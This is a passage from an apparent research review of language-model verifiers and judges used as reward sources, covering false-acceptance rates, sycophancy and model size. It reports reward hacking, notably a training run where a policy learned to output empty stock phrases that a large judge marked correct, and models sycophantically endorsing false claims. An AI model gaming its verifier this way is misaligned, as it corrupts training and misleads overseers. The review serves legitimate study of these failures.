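The panel is also a weak point because its members are language models. If they tend to give credit for the same half-met criteria as the judge, comparing the judge with the panel will not reveal those false acceptances. The researchers examined cases in which a judge gave credit that the whole panel refused. In about a third of them, the response met only some parts of a criterion, and in another third, the judge credited something the response never stated.

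Thakur and colleagues' judges did the same with under-specified answers to trivia questions. Judges thus accepted partly right answers on three different tasks. This is a narrower fault than a general tendency to accept answers, and it suggests that how lenient a judge looks will depend on how many of the wrong answers are partly right.

### Model-based verifiers that reject too much

AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, is one of the harshest model-based verifiers on record. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that, without a reference answer, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers to grade-school problems but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The test used 747 right answers and 747 wrong ones, which the researchers made by changing numbers in correct answers. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect than altered numbers.

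AceMath-7B-RM produces a score, so somebody has to choose the cutoff at which an answer passes. Its two error rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.3 and a criterion of +0.9, which is far on the harsh side. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the same model with a neutral cutoff would accept about 12% of wrong answers and reject about 12% of right ones. The harshness therefore comes from the cutoff as much as from the model. Another reward model in the study accepted 21.6% of wrong answers in mathematics and rejected 32.4% of right ones. A third, which judged computer programs, accepted 53% of wrong ones and rejected 23.3% of right ones, so it was lenient and also poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

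Specialised verifiers, which developers train on labelled verdicts, can be just as harsh even with a reference. Li and colleagues tested several against human experts' labels on answers to university-level and competition questions. Four models from the xVerify family accepted only 54% to 65% of correct mathematics answers. According to the researchers, such verifiers avoid false acceptances by rejecting loosely matched answers, and so miss valid ways of writing the same answer.

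They report accuracy and recall but not false-acceptance rates, which can be calculated because the mathematics figures are consistent with 362 right answers out of 999. The table gives the results for mathematics and one row for chemistry. Every verifier in the table received the reference answer and the complete response.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
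| xVerify-8B | 4% | 44% |
| xVerify-8B, chemistry | 4% | 4% |
| General-verifier | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verdict of up to 8 tokens | 30% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verdict of up to 4,000 tokens | 5% | 52% |

The first two rows show the same verifier, which has almost no bias towards accepting or rejecting answers in chemistry but rejects nearly half of the right answers in mathematics. General-verifier is also a specialised model, yet it is one of the most lenient in the study, so training a model to verify does not in itself make it harsh.

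The last two rows, for Qwen2.5-7B, are more surprising. With a short verdict, this ordinary chat model accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects only 8% of right ones, as the studies above would suggest. With the same questions, responses and prompt, but room to write a long verdict, it rejects more than half of the right answers. Its criterion moves from about −0.4 to +0.9, and its discernment (d′) drops slightly, from about 1.9 to 1.6. Accuracy barely changes, at 78.2% with the short limit and 77.9% with the long one.

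### What decides the direction

Changing the output limit was enough to reverse Qwen2.5-7B's bias, so a fixed tendency of language models to accept cannot explain these results. Training can also remove a bias. Sun and colleagues trained two open models on about 100,000 judgements, with a second stage aimed at failed runs that look successful. The larger model accepts 13.8% of failed runs and rejects 15.0% of successful ones, so it no longer favours acceptance, though it is not the best judge.

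Whether a judge has a reference does not determine which way it errs either. The small judges in *SLMJury* had references and were lenient, at least by the program's count, while AceMath-7B-RM had none and was harsh. Lacking a reference may still make a judge more lenient, because a judge that cannot find a mistake has little reason to reject an answer. Gupta and Joshi cite one result consistent with this: the share of wrong answers that a reference-free verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger, presumably because a stronger model makes more convincing mistakes. The size of this effect is unknown, because the studies above differ in task, models and standard of truth, and none gave the same judge the same answers with and without a reference.

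The direction of error depends more clearly on the task. Lenient verdicts are common where a wrong answer can be partly right, or where the judge has to rely on the answer's own account of what happened. They are less common where the verifier only has to decide whether two expressions are equal, but there it may reject a right answer written in an unfamiliar form. This would explain how xVerify-8B can be harsh in mathematics and neutral in chemistry, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

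A general chat model with an ordinary judging prompt probably tends to have a low threshold for accepting answers, though training, a cutoff or the format of the verdict can override this default. The evidence for the default is fairly good. Comparisons with human labels found it in judgments of student programs, trivia and computer use, including in 23 of the 27 judges of computer use. The evidence is weaker for the best recent models, some of which are nearly balanced and a few of which are strict.

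Prompts can also shift a judge's threshold for accepting answers, though the effect varies by model. Laddha and colleagues told judges to act as a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began accepting wrong answers with plausible reasoning, while Qwen3-14B's accuracy changed by about a tenth of a point. Telling a judge to be strict can also lower its accuracy. When Phi-4-mini was allowed to reason at length, a prompt to act as a highly critical reviewer cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, because its reasoning led it to reject right answers.

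## Sycophancy as an explanation for false acceptance

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a person says or presents, whether or not it is true. It is an obvious suspect when a verifier accepts too much, and Jain and colleagues' term "agreeableness bias" invites the comparison. The argument has three premises:

1. Training on human approval makes language models agreeable.
2. Judging an answer that somebody presents engages the same disposition.
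3. A verifier therefore accepts answers when it is in doubt.

There is good evidence that training models on human approval encourages them to agree with people, but much less evidence that this tendency carries over to judging, where the verifier usually sees an answer that isn't attributed to anyone.

### What approval training does

Developers train most chat models partly on people's preferences between responses. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites evidence that people, and the preference models that stand in for them, give higher ratings to responses that affirm the user. If agreeing scores higher than correcting, training for a high score will produce more agreement. According to the literature review in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), preference-based tuning amplifies sycophancy when a user keeps pushing back,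 while larger scale and training for reasoning strengthen resistance.

### False claims from a user

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, asked ten models to prove 504 false theorems. They used a language model to turn 2025 competition problems into plausible falsehoods, and an olympiad medallist checked the results. GPT-5, the best performer, still produced a "proof" 29.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.2% of the time.

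Difficulty accounts for some of this. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version of 47.7% of the problems it could not solve in their original form, and 21.5% of those it could. Most of the other models showed a similar gap, although GPT-OSS-120B had almost none (43.2% and 42.4%).

The wording of the request also matters, because "prove this" presupposes that the theorem is true. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check the statement first, DeepSeek-V3.1's sycophancy rate fell by 34.1 points, or about half. A verifier's prompt already asks for a check, so *BrokenMath* probably overstates how often a verifier would make this mistake.

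*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, some of which began with a suggestion from a simulated student, such as "Is it C?". Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and right ones raised it by up to 14.7. Smaller models were more affected. GPT-4.1-nano switched to an option the student had mentioned on 18.8% of questions, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and 4.4% for GPT-4o.

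The near-symmetry suggests that mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it, whether it is right or wrong. But Arvin did not test suggestions from anyone other than the student, so the experiment cannot separate deference to a person from the effect of seeing an option mentioned. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not work through the question first.

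### Deference or inability to check

A model that adopts a user's wrong answer may recognize the error and defer to the user anyway, or it may be unable to recognize the error. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, separated these cases using 103,939 replies from eight models. Each conversation began with a neutral question. The user then pushed a particular answer three times, with increasing insistence, and the researchers recorded whether the model endorsed that answer at the end.

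The models adopted the user's wrong answer about established facts in only 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, they adopted it more often when it was harder to refute. The researchers measured this difficulty as the smallest number of clues that together rule the answer out. Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough, and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16. The user was equally insistent in both cases, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the difference.

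Yang and colleagues also checked whether each model could solve each puzzle before they pushed a wrong answer on it. On the deep puzzles, where refuting that answer took at least four clues, models adopted it in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not.

| Model and setting | Deep puzzles solved before pressure | Wrong answer adopted |
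|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | 69.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, maximum reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 24.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 98.1% | 0% |

The fall from 19.2% overstates the benefit for Claude Sonnet 5, because some of its replies on the hardest items exceeded the length limit and are missing from the maximum-reasoning results. On conversations it completed in both settings, the fall was 7.8 points. Even so, neither model adopted a wrong answer on any reasoning problem when it could reason at length.

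Models therefore yielded on these puzzles mostly because they could not check the answer. Sycophancy is still relevant, because a model that cannot check an answer does not have to agree with it. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna failed three-quarters of the deep puzzles but adopted the user's answer on only an eighth of them. Reasoning also did not always reduce agreement when there was nothing to check. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed about 90% of users' personal choices both with and without reasoning.

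In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and counted a model as certain of an answer if it gave the same one every time. When a user then suggested a randomly chosen wrong option that differed from the model's answer, models switched on 10% to 29% of the questions they were certain about, depending on the subject, and on 30% to 40% of those they were uncertain about. The researchers call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy". But a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and they did not separate right initial answers from wrong ones, so some of the switches may have been by models that had no sound basis for their first answer.

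### From conversation to judging

Sycophancy can explain lenient verifiers only if it persists when a model is grading an answer rather than talking with a user. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested something close to this in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They collected questions on which a model disagreed with another model, then showed it the other model's answer either as a user's rebuttal or side by side with its own answer for a neutral judgment. The other model's answer was right in about half of the cases. The table gives averages over eight models, with d′ and c calculated from those averages.

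| Presentation of the challenging answer | Right challenges accepted | Wrong challenges accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, model acts as judge | 55.7% | 31.1% | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| User's rebuttal with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Request to assess the bare answer | 31.7% | 16.4% | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| "The answer should be C" | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.8 | −1.1 |

How an answer was presented mainly changed the models' threshold for accepting it, as expected if sycophancy explains false acceptance. The change was large between the last two rows, where models saw an answer without reasoning. They accepted 75.7% of wrong answers when these were bluntly asserted and 16.4% when formally asked for an assessment. Part of the gap may arise because "The answer should be C" reads like an instruction. Still, the results suggest that asking for an evaluation suppresses much of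 the deference seen in conversation. GPT-4o-mini was an exception and accepted more challenges when acting as a judge than when a user gave full reasoning.

These judges were choosing between their own earlier answer and another one, whereas a verifier usually gets one response and has no earlier answer of its own.

Shapira and colleagues told four recent models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. A verifier could therefore be swayed in the same way even when no user will see its verdict, but the finding also makes this behavior look less like an attempt to win approval. The researchers argue that models treat any claim in a prompt as evidence and give some claims too much weight. If so, a verifier may treat a response submitted for grading as evidence that the response is correct.

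Their experiments on the internals of two smaller models support the same conclusion. Setting 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero made the models less likely to follow a user's false claim, but also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. It had no consistent effect on a related fault, excessive praise for a user's work. Grading is at least as similar to giving feedback on work as it is to answering a question that contains a false hint, so evidence about false hints may not apply to grading.

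### Other reasons to accept in doubt

A verifier may accept any answer in which it finds no error. Suppose that it accepts 96% of right answers at either difficulty, but finds the mistake in 90% of wrong answers to easier problems and only 50% of wrong answers to harder ones. On the harder problems, its false-acceptance rate rises from 10% to 50%, d′ falls from 3.0 to 1.8, and c moves from −0.2 to −0.9. The change in c makes the verifier look much more lenient, although it still follows the same rule.

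Accepting in doubt can also be rational. A verifier that expects most answers to be right will make the fewest mistakes if it accepts borderline ones. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, the most accurate threshold is

c = ln[(1 − π) / π] / d′

where π is the share of answers the verifier expects to be right and ln is the natural logarithm. If π is 50%, c is zero. If π is 90% and d′ is 2, c is −1.1, and the verifier accepts 98% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. If d′ is only 1, c is −2.2 and it accepts 96% of wrong answers. The less a verifier can tell from the answer itself, the more it should rely on its expectation. That policy suits a set like the student-program comments, of which 92.5% were valid. It suits the early training of a weak policy very badly.

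The expectation might come from skewed training labels. A model that has seen many more acceptances than rejections may accept by default. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers indirect support, since it measured correction rather than verdicts. It found that 14 models often corrected errors in the user's prompt but missed identical errors in their own output. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced this blind spot by 76%, so the mix of training examples strongly affects whether a model corrects a mistake.

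A verifier may also share the policy's mistakes. If it in effect solves the problem itself and compares results, a wrong answer that matches its own will look right. A separate possible cause is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traces self-preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is.

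The explanations make different predictions about what happens if the answer stays the same and only its stated source changes.

| Explanation | From the user | From a stranger | From the model itself | What should move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Most lenient | Less lenient | Less lenient | Threshold |
| No error found | No change | No change | No change | Discernment, as problems get harder |
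| Expectation that answers are right | Depends on the user's apparent reliability | Depends on the stranger's | Depends on the model's view of its own | Threshold |
| Skewed training labels | No change, unless the labels varied by source | Same | Same | Threshold |
| Shared mistakes | No change | No change | No change | Discernment, when policy and verifier are alike |
| Self-preference | Less lenient | Less lenient | Most lenient | Threshold, or discernment if wrong answers gain most |

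If self-preference comes purely from familiar wording, the verifier will favour its own text however the prompt labels the source, and a label alone will not trigger this preference.

A change in c alone is not enough to identify sycophancy as the cause. The formulas give the same result whether the verifier lowers its threshold or something in the prompt makes every answer look more correct by the same amount. Sycophancy, trust in a source and a persuasive explanation can therefore all produce the same shift in c.

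Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, produced such a shift without any user pressure. Fourteen models judged answers to questions about images, without a reference answer. When the answers came without explanations, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones, so they were already lenient (c of about −0.5). When the researchers added a short explanation supporting each answer, the rejection rates fell to 29.7% and 12.6%. On average, c fell by 0.39, and d′ did not clearly change.

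The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text with no relevant detail made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better on average than plain ones. On a set of easy questions that the judges answered with 93.2% accuracy, persuasive explanations still lowered rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%, so the judges' inability to answer does not fully explain the effect.

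Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, held the user constant and varied the argument offered for a wrong answer to a probability problem. Models' accuracy fell by 11% in relative terms when the user gave only the number, by 7% when the user added a flawed justification written for the experiment, and by 34% when the user added a wrong justification that another model had produced. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. Verifiers that read a policy's full response regularly encounter wrong justifications produced by a model.

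### Changing the source of an answer

Experiments that vary the source of a claim give sycophancy mixed support. Shapira and colleagues attached the same false claim to different sources, and models followed it more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, as sycophancy predicts. But they followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, and more often still as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. These results fit an explanation based on apparent reliability better than one based on pleasing the user, although the models were answering questions, not grading answers.

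*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) comes closer to grading. It compares how models judged the same content when it was presented as a third party's and as the user's own. Models softened or, more often, withheld negative judgments when it was presented as the user's. Some of the material came from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Such questions have no answer key, so the experiment cannot show whether the kinder judgments were less accurate.

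In tasks with a right answer, models are often most lenient towards themselves. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in a model's own reasoning, then repeated it word for word in a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected none of 30 arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but 60% when a user message repeated them. Sycophancy predicts that a model would correct the user less often than itself. However, repeating a claim in a separate message also makes it easier to single out, so the change of source may not explain the whole difference. *BrokenMath* similarly reports that models "proved" false theorems up to 15.6 points more often when the conversation made it seem that they had proposed the theorems themselves.

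Khullar and colleagues ran the closest test to real verification. Models wrote patches for software bugs and rated their correctness from 0 to 10, either in a fresh context, with the patch in the user's message, or in the conversation where they had written it. Test suites determined which patches worked. Discernment, measured as the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one, was 99% in the fresh context, 92% when the model rated its patch in a later turn and 89% when it did so in the same response. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to d′ values of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7.

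The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches, so the threshold did not shift uniformly. Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect, so the label alone does not explain the drop. The models were stricter when the patch arrived in the user's message, which is hard to reconcile with deference to users. But there was no opinion to defer to, because the user had not claimed to have written the patch or said that it worked.

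None of these experiments measures how a model's false acceptance and false rejection rates change when the same answers are attributed to the user instead of a stranger. The link between sycophancy and false acceptance is therefore inferred, mostly from conversations in which a user argues for a wrong answer. In RLVR, the verifier usually receives a question and an unattributed response. Sycophancy could make it lenient only if it treats that response as something the user believes. It can also accept a wrong answer because it misses an error or is misled by a plausible explanation, and neither requires a user.

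## Whether larger verifiers accept fewer wrong answers

Larger models tend to judge ordinary answers more accurately, as we would expect if verifiers accept wrong answers because they cannot find the mistakes. But in one study, some of the largest judges were also the most likely to accept answers with no content. In another, verifiers of nearly every size missed more mistakes when the answers came from a stronger model.

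### A training run that collapsed

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that went wrong. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same family that is about ten times larger. The verifier received the question, the response and the reference answer, and replied YES or NO. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

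After training, the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of its responses, it wrote only the same short phrase, a stock opening that introduces reasoning, with nothing after it. Nearly all the rest were similar phrases. None of these responses contains an answer, yet the verifier marked about 90% of them correct. A policy could get more reward this way than by solving the problems, unless it solved nearly all of them correctly. Training can reinforce such a response only after the policy has produced it by chance, but worked solutions often begin with phrases like these.

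### How often judges accept an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues then tested 12 judges on ten responses that contained no answer, so every acceptance was a false acceptance. Some responses were only punctuation or blank space, and the others were brief opening phrases in four languages. They submitted each one as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five test sets. The judges saw the reference answer, and the general-purpose models were instructed to reply NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

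Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses on average and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. The average rates were much lower for GPT-4o (14.6%), Claude Sonnet 4 (12.4%) and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI (6.0%). Some individual rates were much higher than these averages. GPT-4o accepted one of the ten responses on 53.6% of grade-school mathematics questions, and o1 accepted the same response on 37.3%. For training, the worst case matters more than the average, because a policy can earn reward with a single response that the verifier accepts.

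The researchers ran the same test on seven Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The table also gives two measures of how well each model judged ordinary answers. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with human judges beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Acceptance of empty answers | Kappa with humans (500 answers) | Accuracy on a public test of verifiers |
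|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Lowest | 0.10 | 55% |
| 1.5B | High | 0.83 | 84% |
| 3B | High | 0.82 | 88% |
| 7B | Low (12.6%) | 0.80 | 89% |
| 14B | Low | 0.88 | 92% |
| 32B | High | 0.88 | 93% |
| 72B | High (66.8%) | 0.88 | 94% |

The smallest model has the lowest false-acceptance rate but is useless because its agreement with people is barely above chance. As model size increases, acceptance of empty answers rises sharply, falls at 7B and 14B, and rises again at 32B and 72B. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mid-sized models offer the best balance. The evidence is stronger for 14B than for 7B, which agreed with the human judges slightly less than the 1.5B model did.

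Accuracy on ordinary answers does not reveal the rise in false acceptance at the top of the size range. It increases with each step up in model size because ordinary test sets contain few or no empty answers. A developer who chose a verifier by accuracy would therefore pick the 72B model.

The curve may be specific to Qwen2.5. Llama-3-8B accepted 76.9% of empty answers, almost as many as Llama-3-70B and about six times as many as Qwen2.5-7B. The difference between the two families at similar size was therefore larger than the difference across a ninefold change in size within Llama-3.

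### Solving the question instead of comparing answers

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the curve reflects four ways of judging. The 0.5B model compares text literally and rejects whatever looks different. The 1.5B and 3B models recognise rough similarities, such as a shared unit or symbol, but cannot check the details, so they output YES too often. The 7B and 14B models can compare two answers precisely and are still cautious. The 32B and 72B models tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution. They output YES if the two agree, even though they were not asked to check the reference.

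This is a hypothesis. The researchers had noticed Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally solving the question against its instructions, but they seldom saw other models do so. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference, so that the judge could not solve it.

| Questions | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
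| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME (olympiad-level problems) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Mixed school and university subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

The large effect on mathematics shows that the question was causing the errors, but not that the judge was solving it. The prompt allowed only a one-word verdict, so the judge could not write out a solution. It may have replied YES just because the reference was a plausible answer to the question. Even without seeing the question, the 72B model still accepted half of the empty answers to open-ended questions, which self-solving cannot explain.

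A separate experiment supports the hypothesis better. To test whether reasoning would make judges more robust, the researchers told four of them to reason step by step before the verdict and took the majority verdict of five attempts. This also let the judges try to solve the question themselves. If they did, they should accept empty answers mainly on problems they can solve. The table shows acceptance with a one-word verdict, then with written reasoning.

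| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

With written reasoning, all four judges accepted the most empty answers on the easiest problems and the fewest on the hardest. The Llama models had shown no such pattern with one-word verdicts, so self-solving probably does not explain why they accepted so many empty answers in that setting. The effect of written reasoning was clearest in the 7B Qwen model, which had been one of the more robust judges. When it wrote out its reasoning, it accepted empty answers to grade-school problems as often as the 72B model did without reasoning. The advice to choose a mid-sized judge may therefore hold only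 for judges that give their verdict immediately.

Written reasoning had mixed effects outside mathematics too. On the mixed-subject questions, acceptance fell from 51.4% to 5.3% for the 72B Qwen model but rose from 9.0% to 34.6% for the 7B one.

Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B became much harsher when it was allowed to write a long verdict. This seems to conflict with the results above, but they tested real answers to much harder questions. A judge that compares the reference with its own solution will say YES when it solves the problem and NO when it gets it wrong, whatever the response contains. This could make the same model lenient on easy questions and harsh on hard ones, although neither study tested this directly.

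### Retraining the judge

Extra training nearly eliminated these false acceptances. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 ordinary responses that Qwen2.5-72B had labelled right or wrong. They added another 20,000 solutions, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled wrong. None of the ten test responses was in this training data. After training on all 180,000 examples, a 7B judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. A 32B judge accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% in the worst case.

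Neither judge became noticeably harsher on ordinary answers. The 7B judge's kappa with humans was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, and training raised its accuracy on the public test from 89% to 94%.

An earlier judge, trained from the same 7B model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, without the fragments, accepted 1.1% of empty responses on average, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The ordinary examples therefore account for most of the average improvement. Adding the fragments mattered more in the worst case, where it lowered the acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The large effect of the ordinary examples is surprising because their labels came from a judge that accepts two-thirds of empty answers, but that judge presumably labels real responses well.

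Specialised training does not always have this effect. General-verifier, another model trained to check answers, accepted 9.7% of empty responses on average but 87% in the worst case. Gupta and Joshi also point out that Zhao and colleagues tested the retrained judges only on fixed responses, not as the source of reward in a training run.

### Verifiers without a reference answer

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on realistic wrong answers, which should be harder to reject than empty responses, without giving the verifiers reference answers. Fourteen open models with 2B to 72B parameters, plus GPT-4o, each answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model also judged the answers of all 15, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15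 models solved it.

Problem difficulty mainly affected how well verifiers recognised right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, false rejections reached 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. Difficulty had no consistent relationship with how well verifiers detected wrong answers.

The explanation is again that verifiers solve the problem themselves. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same colours is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag share the colour that Alice moved. GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, rejected a correct response because its own solution required Bob to return one particular ball and gave 1/5. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained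 a mistake in its own solution.

Verifiers' own solutions therefore lead to different errors in the two studies. A verifier that has a reference answer and solves the problem correctly may accept an empty response because its own solution matches the reference. When no reference is given, a verifier that solves the problem incorrectly rejects right answers because they differ from its own.

Solving the problem can make a verifier worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, then accepts only the responses that match its choice. It rejects every right answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because a wrong response has an even chance of matching the verifier's choice between the two wrong options. Its J is 1 − 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance results on hard reasoning problems with few options.

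*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a study of how a model can learn from a stream of claims that may be false, reports similar results. It tested a 14B model and a 3B model as judges that decided which claims to accept. Both models' errors were mostly false rejections, and both tended to favor their prior beliefs.

### When a more capable verifier helps

Zhou and colleagues measured a verifier's ability by how many of the problems it could solve, not by its size. A smaller model can solve more problems than a larger one, as Qwen3-32B did compared with the older Qwen2.5-72B. Across all problems, better solvers were better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear, but it was more complicated when the problems were separated by difficulty.

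On mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 20% to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as verifiers. Solving ability made little difference to verification here, perhaps because even the best verifier solved too few of the problems to check answers reliably.

On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, verification ability rose steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. A more capable verifier is most likely to be worth its cost on these problems.

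Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. Being able to solve a problem was not enough to detect a subtle mistake in another solution to it.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as filters that keep only the answers they judge correct. GPT-4o had little advantage on very easy or very hard problems, or when the answers came from a strong model. On reasoning problems answered by the strongest model in that comparison, both filters accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted more of them than Qwen2.5-7B did.

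### How a verifier can become more lenient as the policy improves

False acceptance depended more on the strength of the model that wrote the answers than on problem difficulty. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. False acceptance rose with the strength of the answering model for nearly every verifier and in all three subjects. Verifiers were also slightly better at recognising right answers from stronger models.

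Weak models make mistakes that a reader can spot without solving the problem. They contradict themselves, get basic arithmetic wrong or never give an answer. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, it correctly wrote that the sum is odd if exactly one of them is 2, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a language model, which found fewer easily spotted errors in the wrong answers of stronger models.

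Mislabelled answers may account for a little of the effect. Suppose 2% of right answers are mislabelled as wrong. If a model is right half of the time, only about 2% of its answers labelled wrong are really right. If it is right 95% of the time, the share is about 28%, and a verifier is correct to accept those answers. But to explain the whole rise from 32% to 83%, more than three-quarters of the strong model's answers labelled wrong would have to be right. The researchers also used several checkers to catch right answers that their main program had missed.

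The policy becomes stronger during training, so the same verifier may accept a growing share of its wrong answers. The table uses the two false-acceptance rates above, and its other figures are invented.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's answers that are right | 30% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 97% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32% | 83% |
| J | 0.58 | 0.14 |
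| Criterion, c | −0.41 | −1.42 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 81% |
| Precision | 55% | 82% |

The verifier has not changed, but its criterion makes it look far more lenient because the policy's right and wrong answers are both more convincing than before. J, the extra reward for a right answer, falls by about three-quarters. Accuracy and precision both rise because most of the answers are now right, so a developer who tracked only those two figures would think the verifier was improving.

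Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training, so this remains a prediction. Gupta and Joshi call it a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer. The effect should be weaker for these verifiers, because a convincing argument does not change whether the final answer matches the reference. Some other verifiers offer more direct evidence. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps and became less accurate as training went on. They also cite a weak judge that applied medical rubrics. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the response did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

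### Newer and reasoning judges

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or early 2025. Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of their work with two later models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Both were better at finding mistakes in answers to easier problems than to harder ones, a pattern that ordinary models had not shown. But they too missed more mistakes when the answers came from stronger models, as did the much larger Qwen3-235B, which did not use extended reasoning.

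Among Qwen3 judges, the gains from size are clearest among the smallest models. In Laddha and colleagues' test of small judges with a reference, accuracy with a ten-token verdict rose from 67.9% at 0.6B to 84.1% at 1.7B and 87.6% at 4B, but only to 89.5% at 14B. Errors in the study's own answer-checking program may have lowered the top scores. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges up to 32B, mostly on choosing the better of two responses. Only the gain from 1.7B to 4B remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only on two of the four datasets. Because choosing between responses is a different task from accepting or rejecting one, this study provides only indirect evidence about false acceptance.

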